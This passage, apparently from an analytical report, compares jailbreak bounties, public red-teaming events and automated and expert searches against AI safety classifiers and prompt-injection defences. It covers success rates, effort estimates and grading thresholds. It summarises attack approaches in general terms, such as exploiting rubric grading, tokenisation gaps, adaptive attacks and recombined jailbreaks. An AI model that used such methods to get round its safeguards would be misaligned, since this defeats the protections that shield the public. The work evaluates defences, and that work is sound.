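The demo gives a tighter bound than the production search, even though somebody broke the demo and nobody broke the production system. (If the borderline jailbreak counts as a second find, the two bounds are nearly the same.) At the demo's rate of one find per 3,700 hours, a search of 1,736 hours would find nothing 63% of the time. Counting attempts instead of hours gives 52%. The failure to find a universal jailbreak in the production system is therefore almost no evidence that it is stronger than the demo system. Evidence for that has to come from other results, such as the number of high-risk finds.

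As in the agent contests, these rates are averages over everyone who searched. The person who made the high-risk find on the production system reported 30 hours of work, compared with the average of 1,736. Someone who turns out to be good at this may need about a week to make a find.

### Why one hour isn't worth another

Almost everything else changed between the three main searches, so the bounds can't be compared as directly as the table suggests.

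| | Prototype | Public demo | Production system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Questions | ten, on four kinds of weapon | eight, on chemical weapons | eight, on four kinds of weapon |
| Who could take part | 405 invited people | anyone | participants in Anthropic's bounty |
| Top reward | $15,000 | $20,000, announced on the third day | $35,000 |
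| Feedback | one resubmission, after hearing which answers had passed | an automatic grade at once | sample questions with their grading rubrics |

The strictness of the classifiers may matter more than anything in this table. The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, too much for any company to accept. Sharma and colleagues also built a later version for chemical weapons, which added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. The demo probably used something similar, since it also covered chemical weapons. If so, its safeguard was much more permissive than the prototype's, which would be enough to explain why people broke the demo and not the prototype. The production system refused 0.05% of traffic, so its clean record is more impressive per hour of testing than the prototype's.

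Feedback also helped the demo's participants, who could submit an answer for grading, see that it had failed, change something and try again. Anthropic points out that a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to learn whether they worked. Anthropic also left the demo's classifiers unchanged for the whole week, whereas in normal use it could investigate accounts that kept triggering them and fix weaknesses as it found them.

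The assumption of a constant rate fails even within the demo. All four full passes came in the last two of seven days, which would happen less than 1% of the time if each pass had been equally likely on any day. Participants had to work through eight levels and were presumably learning as they went, so an hour late in the demo was more likely to produce a full pass than an early one. The promise of money on 5 February may also have attracted more skilled participants or made existing ones try harder.

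How the hours are divided among people therefore matters. By the mean estimate, active participants in the prototype bounty spent about 26 hours each, and participants in the demo spent about 11. The universal jailbreak of the exchange classifier took one person 100 hours. A thousand people who each gave up after ten hours might never have found it, despite spending 10,000 hours in total.

The hours themselves are rough. For the prototype, Sharma and colleagues divided time into slots, counted the slots in which each participant sent at least one query, and chose the length of a slot so that the totals matched what 69 participants said in a survey. They warn that people may have overstated their hours. Cunningham and colleagues used the same method for the production system with five-minute slots. A participant who sends one message and then thinks for an hour gets credit for five minutes,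 while a script that runs all night gets credit for the whole night. (In the prototype bounty, leaving out queries that looked automated changed the mean estimate by less than 150 hours.)

The number of attempts is no better a measure. The production search averaged about 114 attempts an hour, or one every half-minute, so many of them can't have involved much thought. Cunningham and colleagues also counted only queries from users whose queries the classifiers had blocked more than 5% of the time, to exclude people who were using the free access for other purposes. This is sensible, but it would also exclude a careful attacker who seldom triggered the classifiers.

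### Half the detail or all of it

Whether a search has found a universal jailbreak depends on how many questions the method must cover and how good the answers must be. Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works on "the vast majority" of questions in a field. When Anthropic announced the prototype results, it required the method to work on all ten questions. Cunningham and colleagues cite the earlier definition but require only "a majority".

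To grade a participant's answer, Anthropic had a model without safeguards answer the same question several times, and used another model to turn those answers into a list of key points. It then counted how many of the points appeared in the participant's answer. At the looser threshold, an answer passed if it scored at least half as high as the average answer from the model without safeguards. At the stricter threshold, it had to match that model's level of detail.

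In the prototype bounty, the two thresholds give quite different pictures of the same 85 reports:

- Nine reports passed on more than six of the ten questions at the looser threshold.
- No report passed on all ten at the looser threshold.
- No report passed on more than five at the stricter one.
- The most successful participant passed on six at the stricter threshold, with all his or her reports combined.

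The prototype search found no universal jailbreaks if a jailbreak must answer every question, and at least nine if half-detailed answers to most questions are enough. Nine in 4,720 hours is about one per 520 hours. The production system's search had one high-risk find in 1,736 hours, under a roughly similar definition. That rate is lower, but with so few finds the difference could easily be luck.

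It isn't clear which threshold is right. Sharma and colleagues read the highest-scoring reports and concluded that participants had mostly exploited the grading. Some had got the model to write very long answers, which earned points for their length, and others had got answers about a harmless subject that shared vocabulary with the forbidden one. One answer scored 8 points out of 12, compared with 10 for the unguarded model's answer, but they judged it much less useful to an attacker. The looser threshold therefore probably overstates what participants achieved.

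The results at the stricter threshold may instead understate what participants could have achieved. Anthropic paid for an answer as soon as it reached half the detail, so participants had no financial reason to improve it further. For the two most recent systems, Anthropic added a 5% bonus for each additional answer with at least three-quarters of the detail, and shifted money from partial jailbreaks to more universal ones.

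Small changes of wording can hide a change of threshold. Cunningham and colleagues report that nobody got answers to all eight questions from the production system at half the detail. For the two-stage system, they say only that no single jailbreak got answers to all eight at a level of detail *similar* to an unguarded model's. That leaves open whether some of its five high-risk finds covered all eight questions at half the detail, which would have made them universal by the standard used for the last generation. (Experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks of the two-stage system.)

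The difficulty and number of questions also affect how many jailbreaks qualify as universal. At the looser threshold, more than 30 of the prototype reports had an acceptable answer to the easiest question, but only four had one to the hardest. A universal jailbreak must get an acceptable answer to every question, so at most four reports could have qualified. A shorter list is also easier to complete. If a method had an independent 80% chance of success on each question, it would succeed on all of ten questions 11% of the time and all of five 33% of the time. In practice, a method that works on one question is more likely to work on others, so the real difference is probably smaller.

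Experts can disagree even about whether a single conversation contains a jailbreak. Katie Moussouris, who helped establish bug bounties, says she is the only outside expert to have read the report that led to the export controls on Fable 5. According to Techzine's *'Fix this code'*, she maintains that the report describes ordinary defensive work, not a jailbreak.

### The standing programmes

Anthropic has kept its invitation-only bounty open since May 2025. Under the current terms, Anthropic grades submissions on a sliding scale at its sole discretion and may indefinitely use and publish whatever participants send in. The NDA covers even jailbreaks that Anthropic has already fixed. One purpose of the programme is to check whether Anthropic's monitoring detects the attacks, but the bounty's public terms do not include those results.

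OpenAI has run a series of biology bounties, each for a named model.

| Target | Announced | Questions | Reward for a universal jailbreak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | ten | $25,000, to the first |
| GPT-5 | September 2025 | ten | $25,000, to the first |
| GPT-5.5 in the Codex desktop app | April 2026 | five | $25,000, to the first |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | a fixed challenge | $50,000 |

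All of these bounties require an application and an NDA. In its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI asked applicants for a short record of their work and a 150-word plan, and also invited testers it already trusted. The NDA extends to communications with the company.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) made winning harder by adding a requirement that the jailbreak not trigger moderation. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept that requirement but made the task easier by halving the number of questions. The higher reward that OpenAI introduced in July 2026 applied to GPT-5.5 as well as GPT-5.6.

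The four announcements don't give the number of entrants, hours, attempts or winners, so we can't do any of the calculations above for OpenAI's bounties. Outsiders can't tell from them whether a prize is unclaimed. OpenAI may have doubled the reward because nobody had won it and skilled people were staying away, or because somebody had won it and the company wanted more winning entries.

Neither company seems to have changed its jailbreak rewards since September 2026. Posts on Anthropic's *Security* page from then until early December include no new jailbreak bounty. In November OpenAI raised its rewards for ordinary software flaws, to as much as $172,000 with bonuses, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). Someone who reports the most serious software flaw can therefore earn over three times as much as someone who finds a universal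 biology jailbreak. Companies also set rewards by what it takes to attract people with the right skills, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI considers the jailbreak less dangerous.

### What an unclaimed prize shows

People decide whether to search for a universal jailbreak before they know if they will succeed, so their incentive is the reward multiplied by their chance of winning it. An unclaimed $35,000 reward therefore doesn't show that a universal jailbreak costs more than $35,000 to find.

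Suppose an expert charges $200 an hour and thinks that 40 hours of work would give a 10% chance of success. The work costs $8,000 and the expected winnings are $3,500, so an expert motivated only by money wouldn't try. But if somebody hired ten such experts for $80,000, and their chances were independent, at least one would find a jailbreak 65% of the time. The prize could therefore go unclaimed because no expert found it worth trying, even though an attacker with a moderate budget could have a good chance of finding a jailbreak.

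The actual payments per hour were low. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in the prototype bounty, or about $20 per estimated hour, and $55,000 in the demo, or about $15 per estimated hour. A few people won most of the demo's money, and nearly everybody else won nothing. If participants had found universal jailbreaks of the prototype once per 1,000 hours, the highest rate consistent with the search results, the top reward would also have been worth $15 an hour to a typical participant. For the production system, $35,000 at one universal jailbreak per 580 hours comes to about $60 an hour.

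People took part anyway, even in the demo's first two days, when there was no prize, which suggests that money wasn't their only motive. Curiosity, reputation and the chance of a job probably matter a good deal to some of them. The reward can therefore also understate the effort people put in, since an unclaimed $20,000 prize may have attracted far more than $20,000 worth of work.

Confidentiality makes reputation a weaker incentive, which fits Barton-Cooper and Gleave's suspicion that NDAs keep some capable testers away. Participants must also trust the company to grade them fairly. Anthropic's record here is mixed. It paid the winners of the demo $25,000 more than it had promised, but a researcher quoted in iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) complains that the company didn't answer his reports of jailbreaks. His complaint is one person's account and may not concern the bounty.

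A bounty also leaves out some people who might find a jailbreak. Anthropic turned away about half of the applicants for its prototype bounty, and a model's scores decided most of the admissions. Some of those rejected may have been good at finding jailbreaks but bad at filling in applications. Criminals and hostile governments wouldn't apply at all, and $50,000 is a trivial sum to a government.

A company could learn more about how large a reward it takes to get a universal jailbreak found if it kept the model, questions and rules fixed and raised the reward in steps until somebody won. Anthropic's top reward has gone from $15,000 to $35,000 since 2024, but the classifiers and grading also changed, so the increase is of little use for estimating that amount. OpenAI came closer to such a test in July 2026, when it doubled the reward for GPT-5.5 and left testing open for another 18 days. If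 it published the number of attempts and successful jailbreaks before and after the change, outsiders could check whether the extra $25,000 had any effect, much as Wang and colleagues did for Google's software bounty. They would have to allow for GPT-5.6, which became a target with the same reward on the same day and probably drew some searchers away.

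## Open red-teaming events with the general public

At the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023, 2,244 people attacked AI models for up to 50 minutes each. If everyone used one full session, that makes about 1,870 hours, slightly more than participants spent on Anthropic's production classifiers. The one high-risk find in the Anthropic search took a single person 30 hours, as long as 36 DEF CON sessions. People with so little time each can't develop any one attack very far, so the value of a public event depends on how many different attacks they try.

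| Event | Who took part | Time per person | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DEF CON, August 2023 | 2,244 people, mostly conference attendees | 50 minutes | Graders accepted 2,702 of 6,384 submissions |
| DEF CON, August 2024 | 495 people at the conference | up to two days | 200 written reports, $7,400 in awards |
| Singapore, November 2024 | 54 invited experts from nine countries | two sessions of two hours | Graders accepted 1,335 of 2,209 submissions |
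| Singapore online round, December 2024 | 308 people from seven countries | any time over 12 days | Graders accepted 1,887 of 3,104 submissions |
| Singapore, January 2026 | more than 80 invited experts from 14 countries | three hours | Six people solved all the tasks in both languages |

### Fifty minutes at DEF CON

About 2,500 people were in line before the doors opened on the first day in 2023. SeedAI, one of the organisers, had flown in 220 students from 18 states. Participants chose from 21 tasks, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit-card number, do a sum wrong or give false information about citizens' rights. The organisers hid the names of the eight models. When participants thought they had completed a task, they submitted the conversation for grading.

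The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, count 17,469 conversations. Graders accepted 42% of the submissions, so about 15% of all conversations led to an accepted find. (The slides themselves print an acceptance rate of 45% and 3.8 conversations per person, but their own counts give 42% and 7.8.)

Those rates are weak evidence about any particular model. Some developers supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied systems with extra safety layers, according to the organisers' report, as summarised in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). The organisers released the conversations as a "semi-public" dataset, without labels identifying the developers.

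People also divided their conversations very unevenly among the tasks. The credit-card task drew 2,350 conversations, while a task about models overcorrecting for minority groups drew 191. If these were split equally among eight models, each model would have had about 294 conversations on the first task and 24 on the second. By the rule of three, even if all 24 had failed, the true success rate could still have been as high as 12%.

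In 50 minutes, a crowd mostly finds problems that ordinary users could run into. The most successful approaches were hard to tell from normal prompting, and the organisers warn that people who mention their preferences may unintentionally get the answer they want to hear instead of a factual one. A bounty hunter has no reason to report this problem, but it could affect far more people than a jailbreak that takes 30 hours to find. The organisers say that data on this scale helps in "pinpointing systemic, vs low-likelihood, harms", which seems fair.

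Some failures turn up by accident. In AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, the organiser who ran an image-model demo at DEF CON a year earlier recalls a visitor who was checking for gender bias. She asked for pictures of good nurses and got images unfit for a workplace. He considers this kind of accidental failure the biggest risk with such models. It is hard to put on a task board because nobody is trying to cause it.

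AI Village advises organisers to limit the number of messages per conversation, at least for easier tasks. Participants then have to try different ideas instead of repeatedly pushing the same one. This makes a short search broader, but it also rules out attacks that need a long conversation.

Breadth also makes grading harder. At a trial run at Howard University, the same organiser couldn't grade several submissions because he lacked the cultural background, and the event needed about one grader for every five participants.

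### Written reports and a qualifying round

The 2024 event at DEF CON targeted OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with a filter called WildGuard. Participants had the harder task of writing a "flaw report" arguing that the model's behaviour contradicted its documentation, and a panel judged whether the flaw was important and the evidence good enough. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) called the event "less flashy and more procedural" than the first.

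In *To Err is AI*, McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) explain the change. A model that gives different answers to the same request will sometimes give a bad one, so one bad answer doesn't show a systematic problem. In effect, the panel wanted evidence about a success rate, whereas the 2023 graders had wanted only one success. The platform recorded every prompt and output, so participants couldn't show only the model's failures.

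The panel returned most reports at the first check, most often because they gave a single example of a known type of failure. During the first day, it began paying $50 for interesting single prompts and $500 for systematic flaws. Participants could mass-produce jailbreaks and collect $50 for each, so the panel stopped paying that award for jailbreaks by the end of the day.

One security engineer began by submitting single prompts. He argued repeatedly with the panel, learned what it wanted and won several larger awards. He earned $2,350, nearly a third of all the money paid. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 awards. In a 50-minute session, he would have had little chance to learn what the panel wanted.

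Another participant, who had a background in policy research, noticed that the documentation seemed to allow legal advice. The participant showed OLMo giving such advice, some of it wrong or invented, and the panel changed the documentation to exclude that use. Most of the others attacked the safeguards, as one would expect of hackers. McGregor and colleagues suspect they were able to judge every report partly because the participants had such similar experience. If so, the 495 people searched less widely than people might assume from their number.

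In the autumn of 2024, the US standards agency NIST piloted its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. Any adult living in the United States could join the online red-teaming exercise, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to make three models fail in everyday roles: a meal planner that should not give harmful food advice, a travel adviser that should not make factual errors, and a film guide that should not reveal spoilers.

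The 30 highest scorers became the pool for an in-person exercise that October at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in security. Two teams tested office software from four model owners against six categories of risk. They also had to judge whether NIST's list of risks was useful for red teaming.

An open online round is one way to find capable people whom nobody could have named beforehand. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes both the online round and the CAMLIS event but gives no success rates. Even with those rates, some lower scorers from the online round would have had to take part at CAMLIS to check whether the round had picked the right people.

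### What other languages added in Singapore

The 2023 DEF CON event included a task about languages other than English, but it drew only 414 conversations, or 2.4% of the total. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) covered many more languages with far fewer people because it recruited by country and assigned each group a language.

Partner institutes in nine countries helped to pick 54 experts in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies for IMDA's 2024 challenge. The University of Tokyo's *Event Report* (2024) describes the two-hour sessions in which the experts tested four models for cultural bias, once in English and once in a regional language. They had to write prompts as ordinary users would. For example, asking which South Korean province has the prettiest people could get a biased answer. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge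 Evaluation Report* (2025), 86% of the biased answers they found took a single prompt.

Of the 1,335 accepted finds, 69.4% were in regional languages and 30.6% in English. These shares don't show how often attempts in each language succeeded. IMDA notes that participants' language skills influenced the result, and people may write more prompts, and subtler ones, in the language they know best.

The participants also widened the list of harms. At workshops before the challenge, each country's group named its main concerns, and the Indian group added caste, which was not among the nine categories the countries shared. A developer working from those nine might never have tested for it.

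The online round admitted many more people. Its graders accepted 61% of submissions, compared with 60% for the invited experts. But the online participants averaged about six accepted submissions each over twelve days, while the experts averaged about 25 in an afternoon's worth of testing.

The 2026 challenge produced success rates. Participants had 90 minutes to extract secrets from seven simulated apps in English and another 90 minutes to try the same seven in their own language. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) sorts the attempts into four broad kinds of attack.

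| Kind of attack | Success rate in English | Success rate in regional languages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploiting gaps in how the app understands a language | 48% | 59% |
| Exploiting how the app breaks up text | 22% | 53% |
| Using social and cultural norms | 38% | 26% |
| Reframing the task | 46% | 47% |

The second kind of attack worked more than half the time in the regional languages, but a team that tested only in English would have considered it the least worrying of the four. The third kind worked more often in English, so testing only in regional languages would also have been misleading.

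These figures could mean that each language has its own weaknesses, or that the same weaknesses are easier to exploit in some languages. The Vietnamese participants provided better evidence that the weaknesses differ. They solved their easy tasks within 30 minutes and then tried Vietnamese prompts on apps in other languages, such as Malay, but the results were not comparable. IMDA concludes that each language has distinct weaknesses. If so, a crowd working only in English would miss many of them, however large it was.

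The size of the differences is less certain. The regional rates are averages over countries, and each country used one of two underlying models. Participants also faced the same seven puzzles twice, so they had an advantage in whichever language came second. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a participant who needed 1.09 hours and 58 techniques to break an app in English and no time at all in Khmer. This is a single case, and if the English attempt came first, practice could explain some of the difference.

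Only six of about 80 participants solved every task in both languages, despite an earlier training session. Large differences between languages showed up within the three hours, but most people needed more time to get through the hard tasks.

### When everyone reads the same instructions

Participants at an event usually get the same instructions, which may push them all in the same direction. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, using AI agents rather than people as the attackers. They had first reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, and found instructions that ranged from one line to several hundred words. Some defined harm in detail and others didn't define it at all.

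The experiment used the instructions from five exercises with human participants, including Anthropic's 2022 crowdworker study. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (physical harm, psychological harm and harm to autonomy) at three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. The broadest version for physical harm named only that category, and the narrowest named a specific poison. For each version, the same attacker model wrote 100 attack prompts and tried them on five models. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results, which another model graded.

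| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Harm described broadly, in more detail, or most specifically | 18.3%, 16.1%, 17.3% |
| Short, medium or long | 18.0%, 14.9%, 19.2% |
| With examples, or without | 21.7%, 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm, or without | 15.1%, 18.7% |

Feffer and colleagues controlled only the kind of harm and the level of detail. Length, examples and definitions came with the original instructions, so some other difference between the five sets could explain the results for these three features. This is a serious limitation for examples and definitions because rewriting the instructions left them unchanged. For those two features, the study compares only five documents, however many attacks the agents made.

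The effect of more detailed instructions varied a lot. On GLM-5.2, the largest model tested, attacks aimed at physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time with the broadest instructions and 5.3% with the most specific. Feffer and colleagues think that naming a severe harm triggers the model's refusals. A broad instruction also lets the attacker choose an easier target. An organiser interested in one particular poison therefore has to name it, even though participants will then succeed less often.

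Changing the kind of harm typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for changing the model. The main patterns also held when a leading proprietary model was the attacker or the target. Feffer and colleagues conclude that a red-teaming exercise can't certify that a model is free of harms that participants weren't told to look for. The uneven numbers at DEF CON fit this, although participants there could choose from 21 tasks and some were more fun than others.

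Shared instructions also make participants less independent. Suppose people respond to examples as the agents did, and an organiser tosses one coin to decide whether everyone's instructions will include them. All participants then have the same chance of success, either 21.7% or 14.4%, and the correlation between any two participants' results is about 0.009. Even with this small correlation, by the formula for correlated searchers, 2,244 people making one attempt each would estimate the average success rate only about as precisely as 106 people whose instructions were each decided by a separate coin toss.

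An organiser could largely avoid this by giving participants different instructions at random. Doing so would also show how much instructions affect what people do, which an experiment with agents can't. People may ignore instructions that an agent would follow closely, or get bored with a task and try something else.

### Display or testing?

Critics call red teaming "security theater" when companies or governments present it as an answer to every AI risk. Public events are open to this criticism because they are partly for show. The director of the White House science office spent an hour trying the tasks at the 2023 event, and AI Village says one of its main reasons for holding the event was to get more people into the field. That is a reasonable aim, but an event can achieve it without making any model safer.

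Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, offer a more useful way to judge such events. They say red teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise" unless an organisation tracks the problems found, fixes them and checks the fixes. They also object to treating red teaming as a hunt for as many clever "gotcha" finds as possible. AI Village names Majumdar among the people it consulted while planning the first DEF CON challenge.

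Kennedy and colleagues, some of whom worked for the nonprofit that helped to run the ARIA, CAMLIS and Singapore events, agree that red teaming is no "silver bullet" but argue that public events can fill gaps left by in-house testing. In-house testers may know too much about what they are testing, rely on the developer's own categories of harm and be too similar to one another. Singapore's results support the last two points. But this argument is about who should do the testing, so it doesn't answer the complaint that the problems they find may never be fixed.

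By that standard the record is mixed. Outsiders can't use the unlabelled data from DEF CON 2023 to check whether a particular developer fixed anything. In 2024 the panel changed OLMo's documentation during the event, which is unusually fast, but a warning in the documentation against using the model for legal advice doesn't prevent the model from giving it. McGregor and colleagues say that participants found jailbreaks the safety programme hadn't accounted for, and that the next versions of OLMo and WildGuard will benefit from the reports.

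IMDA planned to build benchmarks from the failures found in 2024. Running the same prompts on later versions of the four models would show whether those failures had become rarer. But as with Gray Swan's replays, a model could do well on the old prompts and still fail on new ones or in untested languages.

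## In-house, automated and crowd searches of the same safeguards

A study could measure how much in-house testing finds by having a developer's staff and a group of outsiders search the same model with the same safeguards. Both groups would count the same things as successes and record their effort. The most useful result would be the share of the outsiders' finds that the staff already had. If the outsiders found ten kinds of jailbreak and the staff had already found eight of them, in-house testing would have found about 80% of what such outsiders can find.

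Published cases hardly ever allow this calculation. Developers normally fix what their own staff find before outsiders get the model, so the two lists can't overlap much, and the share comes out near zero however good the staff were. Developers also rarely say how many hours their staff spent, and outsiders often define a jailbreak differently. The available comparisons can therefore show that in-house testing missed something, but they are a poor guide to how much.

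### Twelve defences, tested twice

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which retested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, taken from research papers and a few security products. Their designers had already tested them, and most had reported attack success rates near zero. But designers of such defences usually test with a fixed set of old attacks, or with a general-purpose attack program that they haven't adjusted to the defence.

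Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences with adaptive attacks, which change in response to what the defence does. They gave automated attackers plenty of computing power and held a competition with over 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. The automated attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, and the competition's participants beat every challenge.

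The table shows some of the automated results on 80 test cases in which an agent reads planted text. The fixed attack is a single old template. The adaptive search could make up to 800 queries per case.

| Defence | Fixed attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack on GPT-5 Mini | Adaptive search on GPT-5 Mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
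| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PIGuard (filters out suspicious text) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (runs the model twice and compares its actions) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The first row shows what a weak test can miss. Someone who tried only the fixed attack on GPT-5 Mini would have concluded that the model needed no defence, but the adaptive search broke it in three cases out of four. PIGuard held up comparatively well, but with it switched on, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without it.

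Many of the retesters worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, the companies whose in-house testing is in question, so this result does not show outsiders beating insiders. The retesters found more because they searched harder and adapted to each defence. Nasr and colleagues say that the designer of a defence is often in the best position to find its weaknesses, and they advise designers to spend some time attacking it by hand.

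One result supports that advice. When the search attacked Llama 3.3 70B protected by the MELON defence, it succeeded 76% of the time with no knowledge of the defence and 95% of the time with a full description of it. In-house testers have such a description from the start, but outsiders in a competition usually don't. In this competition, they didn't know which model they were attacking or whether any defence was running.

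### People and programs on the same scenarios

Twenty-nine scenarios appeared in both the competition and the automated search, so Nasr and colleagues could compare people with a program directly. In each scenario, at least one participant succeeded. The search succeeded in 20 (69%). Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than it.

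By this measure the program was roughly as good as a strong and persistent participant, and the crowd was better than both. But hundreds of people could try each scenario, while the program got only one run. Nasr and colleagues think it would have done much better with several runs, because its results varied a lot between them.

The benefit of more runs depends on why the program failed in nine scenarios. If each run had a 69% chance of success in every scenario, three runs would break all but about one of the 29. If the program couldn't break those nine at all, more runs would add nothing. Bad luck doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because in the larger set of test cases GPT-5 Mini was the hardest of four models to break in all eight set-ups, with or without a defence. The search also usually stopped making progress after 100 to 200 queries.

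The published query counts make the search look faster than it was. The median number of queries to a first success ranged from 13 to 110, but these medians leave out every case where the search failed. For GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting, the published median is 73.5 queries, but the search failed in 53% of cases, so the median over all cases would be more than 800.

The participants' attack success rates are even harder to interpret. With a filter called PromptGuard, 23.8% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded, compared with 9.3% without it. This is probably because different people tried the two versions, or because they tried the filtered one after some practice, rather than because PromptGuard made the model easier to attack. As in the agent contests, coverage is the better measure.

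The prizes also affected what people submitted. Whoever had the shortest successful attack on a challenge held its $200 prize until a competitor found a shorter one. Nasr and colleagues meant this rule to encourage innovation, but it also rewarded people for shortening a known attack.

Automated search added no coverage on these 29 scenarios because people had already broken all of them. It doesn't seem to have added new ideas either. At a glance, Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among the automated attacks, which fits the earlier finding that two attack programs had mostly reworded a few tricks. A program that only repeats known tricks can still be very useful to a developer, who can run it on every unreleased version of a model without recruiting anyone.

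### AI agents on puzzles set for people

In *AIRTBench*, Dawson, Mulla and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents 70 security challenges that the company dreadnode had set for people. The agents got the same description and starter code as the people, and success meant finding a hidden "flag" in both cases. Dawson and colleagues tested 12 models, nearly all with ten runs per challenge and up to 100 steps per run.

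Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 43 of the 70 challenges at least once, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 39, and Llama 3.3 70B solved none. The agents did best on prompt injection and much worse on attacks that required reconstructing a model's hidden data or breaking into the system around it.

Dawson and colleagues publish human results for 27 of the challenges. People had solved all 27. Models had solved 22, and no model solved the other five in any run. Four of those five had only two to ten human solvers each, but 99 of the 444 people who tried the fifth had solved it. So a crowd's advantage isn't confined to the hardest problems.

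Dawson and colleagues report that the agents took minutes to solve challenges that took people hours or days, and that they were more than 5,000 times faster on hard challenges. It would be a mistake to take that ratio literally.

 

On one challenge the average human time was 2,440 hours, or more than 100 days. That presumably includes time when people were asleep, at work or had stopped trying. The agents' times come only from successful runs. On one hard challenge Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed about nine minutes, but it succeeded in only one run out of ten, and failed runs used about six times as much text as successful ones on average. The agents also had internet access and nearly all the challenges were public, so posted solutions may have helped them.

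Both studies used attackers from 2025. Newer models are much better at security work, so the studies' results probably understate what automated search can do now.

### The price of an automated jailbreak in 2026

In July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI published a newer automated comparison, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which describes a toolkit that recombines parts of known jailbreaks. FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models under the same conditions. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as biology or cyber attacks. It also estimated how much an attacker with the toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak.

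| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
| --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | $24 in its weakest domain, $58 for one that worked in every domain |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | none found, probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none found, probably over $14,000 |

The first two figures are costs of something FAR.AI found, but the $14,000 describes a search that found nothing. Like a bound from the rule of three, it presumably depends on how long the search was, and a longer search that also found nothing would have raised it.

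FAR.AI also found that human skill still matters. Its headline figures assume an attacker who makes little effort, but for some models, an expert who learned from what worked could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. This agrees with the 2025 results. Automated search is now a cheap way to find out that a safeguard is weak, but when it finds nothing, a skilled person may still get through.

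### How long government experts needed

Experts at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) have had more success than any bounty. They found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). Their standard is high, since a jailbreak has to get answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. AISI has also published how long some of the jailbreaks took to find.

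| System | Harmful requests | Experts' time to a universal jailbreak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A leading system of 2024–25 | biology | 10 minutes |
| Another, released six months later | biology | over 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | cyber | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | cyber | a few hours in some cases |

The first two rows are weak evidence for the fortyfold improvement in six months that people often cite, because they describe only two searches. If both systems were equally hard to break and the experts found jailbreaks at a constant rate, one search would still take at least 42 times as long as the other nearly 5% of the time by chance. AISI also picked these two systems as an illustration. Its experts found differences of a similar kind between systems released at about the same time, some of which could be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks. The gap may therefore depend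 more on which developer made the system than on when it was released.

The 10 minutes also exclude most of the searching behind that jailbreak, which somebody else had done, because the experts used a weakness that was already public. On the later system, they had to develop a new method. A developer that blocks every published jailbreak can therefore make the experts take much longer, even if the system has as many undiscovered weaknesses as before.

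The improvement also doesn't extend to every kind of harmful content. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, Davies puts the time needed to get past safeguards at five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Developers have concentrated on biology, where they can also block more requests without getting in the way of ordinary users. AISI thinks the strength of a safeguard depends mostly on how much work the developer has put into it.

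These times are much shorter than those in the bounties. Participants in Anthropic's public demo found one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. At that rate, a seven-hour search would succeed about once in 500 tries. The systems were different, and AISI's experts may have had better access, but these differences probably don't explain the whole gap. An experienced team can probably do in an hour what would take a typical participant many hours.

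### What the developers' own tests had left

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) says that the company ran its full set of safety evaluations on the model, had specialists attack its cyber and biology safeguards, and collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners. AISI's experts then found a universal jailbreak in six hours. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the jailbreak worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had provided, including in longer tasks where the model acts as an agent.

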